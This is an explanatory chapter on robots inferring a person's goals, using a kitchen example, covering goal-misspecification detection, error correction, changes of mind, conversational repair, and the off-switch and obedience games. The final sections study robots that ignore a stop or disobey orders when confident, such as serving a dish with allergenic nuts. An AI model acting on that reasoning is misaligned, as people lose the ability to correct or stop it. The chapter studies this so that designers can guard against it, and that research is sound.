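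A robot that assigns probabilities to possible goals can shift probability from soup to pasta when the spaghetti appears. This doesn't help when the cook is preserving tomatoes, because that goal is not among the ones the robot considers. The robot first has to notice that none of its candidate goals fits what the cook is doing.

### Checking whether any goal fits

When the cook lowered a jar into the pot, the robot became 93% sure the goal was soup because soup explained this action better than pasta or salad did. To detect its mistake, the robot also has to check how well soup explains the action regardless of the alternatives.

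To judge whether an action is surprising, the robot has to compare it with the other actions it expected, because a low probability alone doesn't suggest that the goal is wrong. If someone making soup had fifty equally likely next steps, each would have a probability of 0.02, and the robot would see a 2% event every time she moved. Suppose instead the robot predicts that a person making soup will next chop onions with probability 0.5, add stock with probability 0.3, add salt with probability 0.18 and lower a jar with probability 0.02. Only one soup-maker in fifty would do anything as unlikely as lowering a jar, and only one in 2,500 would do it twice in a row. After the second jar, the robot has good reason to doubt that she is making soup, even though the probability it assigns to soup has risen to 0.996.

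An engineer still has to decide how unlikely an action must be before the robot stops. If the robot stops at every action with a one-in-fifty chance, it will interrupt someone who really is making soup about once every fifty steps.

### Corrections that no known goal explains

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built this check into the inference. Their method uses β, the number in the noisy-rationality formula that sets how reliably a person picks the better action. Engineers usually fix β in advance, but here the robot infers it along with what the person wants. If a goal on the robot's list explains the person's behaviour, the robot infers a high β for that goal. If none does, the behaviour looks random under every goal, and β is low for all of them. Bobu and colleagues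 call β the robot's "situational confidence".

We can apply this to the jar. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the cook is choosing reliably, in which case the earlier likelihoods apply, or that β is 0, in which case she is equally likely to do any of ten things. The probability of the jar is about 0.0084 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. After seeing the jar, the robot therefore gives a probability of 92% to β being 0, and its belief over goals hardly moves:

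| | Soup | Pasta | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the jar | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Belief after the jar, with β fixed | 0.93 | 0.07 | below 0.01 |
| Belief after the jar, with β inferred | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.02 |

Under the earlier penalties of 10 for helping with the wrong meal and 2 for asking a question, guessing pasta now has an average penalty of about 4.5, so the robot asks. It should ask "What are you making?" rather than "Soup or pasta?"

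Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with someone should stop and ask when it has low confidence in every goal. A robot doing a job by itself near a person might ignore a correction it can't explain and carry on.

The researchers tested the idea with a robot arm that carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model included three things that a person might care about: efficient movement, keeping the cup near the table, and keeping it away from the laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand to show what they wanted. When the researchers asked them to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right answer. When the researchers asked them to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the model did not include, the robot's confidence was correctly low for every possible answer.

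The method failed when people started from a different position. Some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it well away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that avoiding the laptop was the goal. Other people took a path that ignored the laptop, so the robot's confidence fell again when it used all twelve demonstrations. The robot made the opposite error when people had to keep the cup near the table. By its formula, the best path drops straight down to the table and then runs along it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot therefore treated a single demonstration of this kind as unreliable, though it inferred the right goal from all twelve together.

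### Learning less from a push

People can also correct a robot by pushing its arm while it works. The robot has to respond at once, so Bobu and colleagues use a quicker estimate. The robot works out how the push would change the things it knows about, such as the height of the cup, and then finds the smallest push that would have had the same effect. Its confidence is:

β = *k* ÷ (2λ × (|actual push|² − |smallest push|²))

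Here *k* is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ sets how much she minds the effort. If she pushes the arm straight down, her push is close to the smallest one that would lower it as far, so β is high, which suggests that she wants the cup lower. If she twists the gripper to stop the coffee spilling and the arm happens to sink a little, a much smaller push would have lowered it as far, so β is low and she was probably correcting something else.

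From β the robot estimates *p*, the probability that it can explain the correction at all, and uses it to limit what it learns:

new weight = old weight − α × *p* × change in the feature

The weight is the robot's estimate of how much she cares about a feature such as height, and α sets the size of its learning steps. Earlier methods in effect set *p* to 1. If a full step would change the weight by 0.4, a *p* of 0.1 reduces the change to 0.04.

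To find out how β relates to *p*, the researchers had another twelve people each deliberately make single corrections. β was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature the person was correcting. Corrections to features missing from the model still changed the features in it, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach it.

In the main study, twelve people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot's model included the feature they had to correct. When the feature was missing, the new method brought the robot significantly closer to the behaviour people were trying to teach than a method with a fixed β did. When the feature was included, the new method's extra caution made no significant difference. People also reported less unintended learning with the new method,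 such as having to undo their corrections. They did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding how they wanted it done.

A robot that ignores a misleading lesson still hasn't learned the right one. It doesn't know that cups should stay upright, just as the kitchen robot doesn't know about preserving. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could switch to a larger set of possibilities, which would need more data and computing. GOOD, which infers goals from conversation, does something similar when it adds new goals to its list.

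They also point out two limits that more careful engineering won't easily remove. A low β may mean a goal is missing or the robot has the wrong model of how people choose, and the method can't distinguish between the two. And the more goals a robot considers, the more likely it is that one will fit a single action by chance. A robot with ten thousand recipes might well find one for soup with a jar in it. It would need to see many different actions before it could rule out every recipe.

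### When the person seems to be making the mistake

A person's action may also fit the shared goal poorly because she has made a mistake. *A dynamic field approach to goal inference, error detection and anticipatory action* (Bicho, Erlhagen and colleagues, 2011) describes ARoS, a robot that watches for such mistakes while it and a person build a toy vehicle. Both know the assembly plan: first the wheels and their nuts, then column 1, then columns 2 and 4, then column 3, and finally the top.

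ARoS infers what the person means to do from how she picks up a part. Gripping it from above means she intends to attach it, and gripping it from the side means she intends to hand it over. A separate part of the control system compares that intention with the steps currently possible. It checks for errors in the goal, such as reaching for a part that belongs later in the plan, and for errors in the means, such as asking for a part already within her reach. When it finds an error, it suppresses the robot's usual helpful response and triggers a correction.

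In one demonstration, the person gripped column 4 from above when column 1 was due. ARoS said, "You cannot insert column 4 yet. First, we need to insert column 1." She picked up column 1 and handed it over. Later she held out an empty hand. The only parts on the robot's side were nuts, which the pair had already used, and column 3, so ARoS inferred that she wanted column 3. But columns 2 and 4 had to be inserted first, so ARoS told her that instead of passing her the part.

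The second case shows why the robot has to infer the goal before it can detect the error, because an empty hand isn't wrong in itself. The researchers set the connections by hand for these demonstrations, so we can't tell from the results how often ARoS would correct someone who was right.

ARoS could easily mistake a deliberate action for an error, because it treats the plan as fixed. Someone who picks up column 4 may be moving it out of the way, or may have decided to build a different vehicle, and ARoS would call both an error. Saying the error aloud gives the person a chance to explain. Foster and colleagues designed their model-railway robot to use such an explanation to update the goal.

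### When she has changed her mind

On a noisy building site, a person may not be able to tell the robot that their goal has changed. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mason who has to stop laying bricks when it rains and goes indoors to put up drywall. He is wearing hearing protection, so the robot has to infer his new goal when he reaches for drywall screws.

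A robot can allow for such changes by assuming a small chance of a switch at every step, as in the stale spaghetti example. Ghose and colleagues compare their method with a version of this called Recursive Bayesian, which they criticize for relying on a short history of actions. If someone has chopped vegetables and then gives up on stew, the vegetables may still be useful for a salad, so the robot should remember them.

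The robot has a list of 30 recipes and many ways to carry out each one. It keeps up to three sets of the person's past actions that might still matter, and adds each new action to all of them. As long as at least one set fits some way of making the current meal, the robot assumes the goal is the same. If none does, it infers that the person has changed her mind.

The robot then decides which of her past actions to keep. It ranks them by how many recipes use them, drops the least widely used first, and looks for a set that fits one meal together with her latest action. In our kitchen, the cook has washed tomatoes, filled a pot, taken spaghetti and then fetched the salad bowl. No meal on the list uses all four. The robot first drops the spaghetti, which the fewest recipes use, but filling a pot still isn't part of making a salad. It then drops the pot too, and the remaining tomatoes and bowl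 fit a salad.

Several sets may fit, so the robot looks a few moves ahead from each and leaves the more revealing steps to the person, as in the kale example.

Ghose and colleagues simulated all 870 possible changes from one recipe to another. One simulated person switched goals once and made no mistakes, another switched once and made a mistake at 10% of steps, and a third never switched. They compared their robot with Recursive Bayesian and with two methods that assume a fixed goal. When the person switched, the robot made its last wrong guess earlier than the other three methods did and guessed right more often. It added few unnecessary steps with all three kinds of person. When the person never switched, the robot and Recursive Bayesian both made their last wrong guess about halfway through, so the robot's advantage in settling on the right meal came from how it handled the change.

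In a trial with a physical robot, one of the researchers began a berry smoothie and then put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The robot detected the change and fetched oatmeal for a parfait. The recursive Bayesian method had trouble adjusting until the last step. One trial with a researcher as the partner shows only that the robot's method can run on real hardware. The person and robot also had to take turns, neither could wait or repeat an action, and the robot needed two to five seconds to choose each move.

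The method detects a change of goal when the cook's actions fit the listed goals poorly, but it then assumes that the new goal is also on the list. If she starts preserving tomatoes, her actions will no longer fit any listed meal, and the robot will discard them one by one until the rest fit one. It would be safer for the robot to count how many actions it discards. It can reasonably ignore the spaghetti to infer that she is now making a salad, but if it can explain her latest action only by discarding nearly all the earlier ones, it should ask her what she is doing.

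### Repair in conversation

People often repair a misunderstanding before anyone acts on it. Blaylock quotes Litman and Allen's example of a cooking lesson, in which a teacher tells a student to add an egg to the shrimp in the blender. The student asks, "The whole egg?" The teacher says yes, but not the shells, and the student adds it. Litman and Allen's program treated such a question as a plan about another plan. It paused the recipe, handled the question about the egg, and then resumed the recipe. The program had similar plans for changing a recipe when something unexpected happened and for introducing a new recipe. Carberry's earlier program could follow talk about complex plans but did not handle corrections or clarifications.

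Not every misunderstanding needs repair. Van Beek and Cohen, whose work Blaylock also reviews, observed that a system can leave an ambiguity unresolved if it would respond the same way whichever meaning was right. By the same reasoning, a robot that thought the goal was soup when it was pasta, but has so far only fetched a pot, can change its belief without saying anything.

Once the robot has put onions in the water, it has to stop, deal with the onions, and find out what it misunderstood. If the cook says only "No!", she could mean that she is making pasta, that she wants soup without onions, or that she wanted the onions later. A robot that treats every "No" as a rejection of the goal will give up on soup even when she objected only to the timing. The robot could instead say, "I thought you were making soup. Should I take the onions out?" She then knows what it believed and can correct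 that belief as well as the action. This also restores common ground, since she may have assumed until then that the robot knew about the jars.

The online game with the circles and the simulated fire alarm both suggest that people can keep trusting a robot that makes mistakes, and the fire alarm suggests that they may do so even when they shouldn't.

Neither experiment tested an apology. A robot that says "sorry" tells the cook that it has registered a mistake but, as with a bare "OK", not which one. If the apology makes her feel better about a robot that is still wrongly trying to make soup, she will be less ready to catch its mistake with the next onion. She can judge whether the robot has corrected its goal by what it does with that onion. A fair test of apologies would compare a robot that only apologises, one that only changes its behaviour and one that does both, and would measure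 whether people's trust matches how often each robot is right afterwards.

### When should the robot yield?

Besides using corrections as evidence, the robot has to decide whether to let the person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this decision to three options. The robot is considering an action and doesn't know whether it would be good or bad for the person. It can act without giving her a chance to intervene, switch itself off, or tell her what it intends and wait. If it waits, she can let it act or switch it off.

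Suppose the kitchen robot is about to tip onions into the pot, and the probability that the cook is making soup is 0.6. Adding the onions is worth +10 to her if she is making soup and −10 if she isn't. Acting at once is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and stopping is worth 0. If the robot waits for her decision and she always judges correctly, it adds the onions only when she wants them, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

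Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person always decides correctly, a robot whose goal is to do what is best for her never does worse by deferring to her, and does better whenever it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. Her decision gives the robot information it lacks, so it has a reason to defer even if it wasn't built to obey.

People do make mistakes, though. If the cook wrongly stops a good action or allows a bad one with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 × (1 − *e*) − 4 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*:

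| How often she decides wrongly | Value of deferring | Advantage over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | 4 |
| 30% | 3 | 1 |
| 40% | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −1 |

Deferring to the cook no longer helps once she errs 40% of the time. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot should defer as long as she is less likely to be wrong than it is, and here its own chance of being wrong is also 40%. If she errs 50% of the time, her decisions are no better than chance, and the robot does better to act. The game also assigns no penalty to waiting. If interrupting her carries the earlier penalty of 2, deferring is no longer worthwhile even when she errs only 30% of the time.

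A flat error rate makes deferring look worse than it does in the original paper's model, where the person errs mainly when little is at stake. In one version of that model, she would decide wrongly 45% of the time when the action would gain or lose 1 point, but only 12% of the time when it would gain or lose 10. Deferring would then be worth 4.8 in our example. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that this choice depends on only five statistics.

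Some people shouldn't have access to a robot's off switch. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that it would be irresponsible to give one to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

A robot can let a person stop it and still keep a wrong goal. Suppose the robot is 93% sure that the goal is soup, believes that the cook decides wrongly 30% of the time, and lets her stop it. By Bayes' rule, it is still 85% sure afterwards, and it may soon bring another onion. If it believed that she was wrong only 5% of the time, the same "stop" would lower its confidence to 41%.

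### Should it obey when it is sure?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that complete obedience has a drawback. In its model, a person repeatedly gives orders and a robot decides whether to follow them. Both aim for what is best for her, but only she knows what that is, and she sometimes orders the wrong thing. The robot can follow every order, or it can infer what she wants from her orders and act on that inference.

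They prove that if the second robot's model of her is correct, it does at least as well as the obedient one on average, and better unless she always gives the best order. Any advantage has to come from disobeying. As the robot learns what she wants, it comes to follow only the orders that serve her. The worse her orders are, the more it can eventually gain, but it also learns more slowly because they are poorer evidence of what she wants.

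If the robot's model is wrong, however, the same reasoning leads it to resist the correction it needs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain what a person wants has no reason to defer to her unless she never errs. This holds whether or not its certainty is justified. After the first jar, our robot was 93% sure that the cook wanted soup, so by the rule for equal stakes it would override any cook it thought was wrong more than 7% of the time. After the second jar, the limit would be 0.4%. The robot would take the cook's attempt to save her jars for a careless mistake in making soup.

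A robot may also disobey an order because it doesn't know about a consideration behind it. Milli and colleagues describe three options that score −1, 0 and 1 on both features the robot knows about. The middle option is never the best, whatever weights the robot gives the features, so a robot that acts on its estimate of a person's preferences will never follow an order to choose it. Suppose the options are three dishes, the features are speed and taste, and the cook orders the middle dish because the other two contain nuts and a guest is allergic. The robot doesn't know about allergies, so it serves the quickest, tastiest dish, which contains nuts.

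Milli and colleagues accept that this can happen, and they first suggest giving the robot a richer model. They found that a robot whose model is missing features disobeys too often, while one with extra, irrelevant features obeys more than it needs to but still does better than a blindly obedient robot. If the robot had considered allergies, or even just the possibility that she minded some ingredient, it could have made sense of her order.

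They also recommend that the robot estimate what she wants by choosing the preferences that would make her orders most likely, without any prior belief about those preferences. With suitable limits on the estimate, this robot obeys her first order whenever any preferences it can represent would make that order the best. If it is about to disobey her first order, that is therefore a sign that its model is missing something, and it can obey instead. With this estimate, the robot also acts the same way even if it misjudges how reliable she is, which is not true of the theoretically best policy.

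Detecting a wrong goal by its poor fit gives a similar answer in the kitchen example. When the robot inferred β as well as the goal, the jar left it only 43% sure that the goal was soup. Adding the onions would then be worth −1.4 on average, and deferring to the cook would be better than acting or stopping if the cook was wrong less than 43% of the time.

These replies are in tension, because a richer model makes a robot more likely to obey but, as Bobu and colleagues warn, also makes it easier for a wrong explanation to fit what the person does. The robot might infer that the person ordered the middle dish because they like its colour. It would then serve the right dish this time but use nuts in the next one.

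Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now engineers should make sure they err on the side of obedience. The case for this is strongest when the order is to stop, because stopping usually does little harm even if the person is wrong. Putting down an onion usually delays the cook by a minute, whereas obeying a mistaken order to "Pour that on the fire" can do great harm. An engineer could therefore have a kitchen robot obey any adult who says "stop", however sure it is that soup is the goal, and let it judge whether to obey other orders. The rule would need exceptions, since a robot holding one end of a heavy pan can't just let go.
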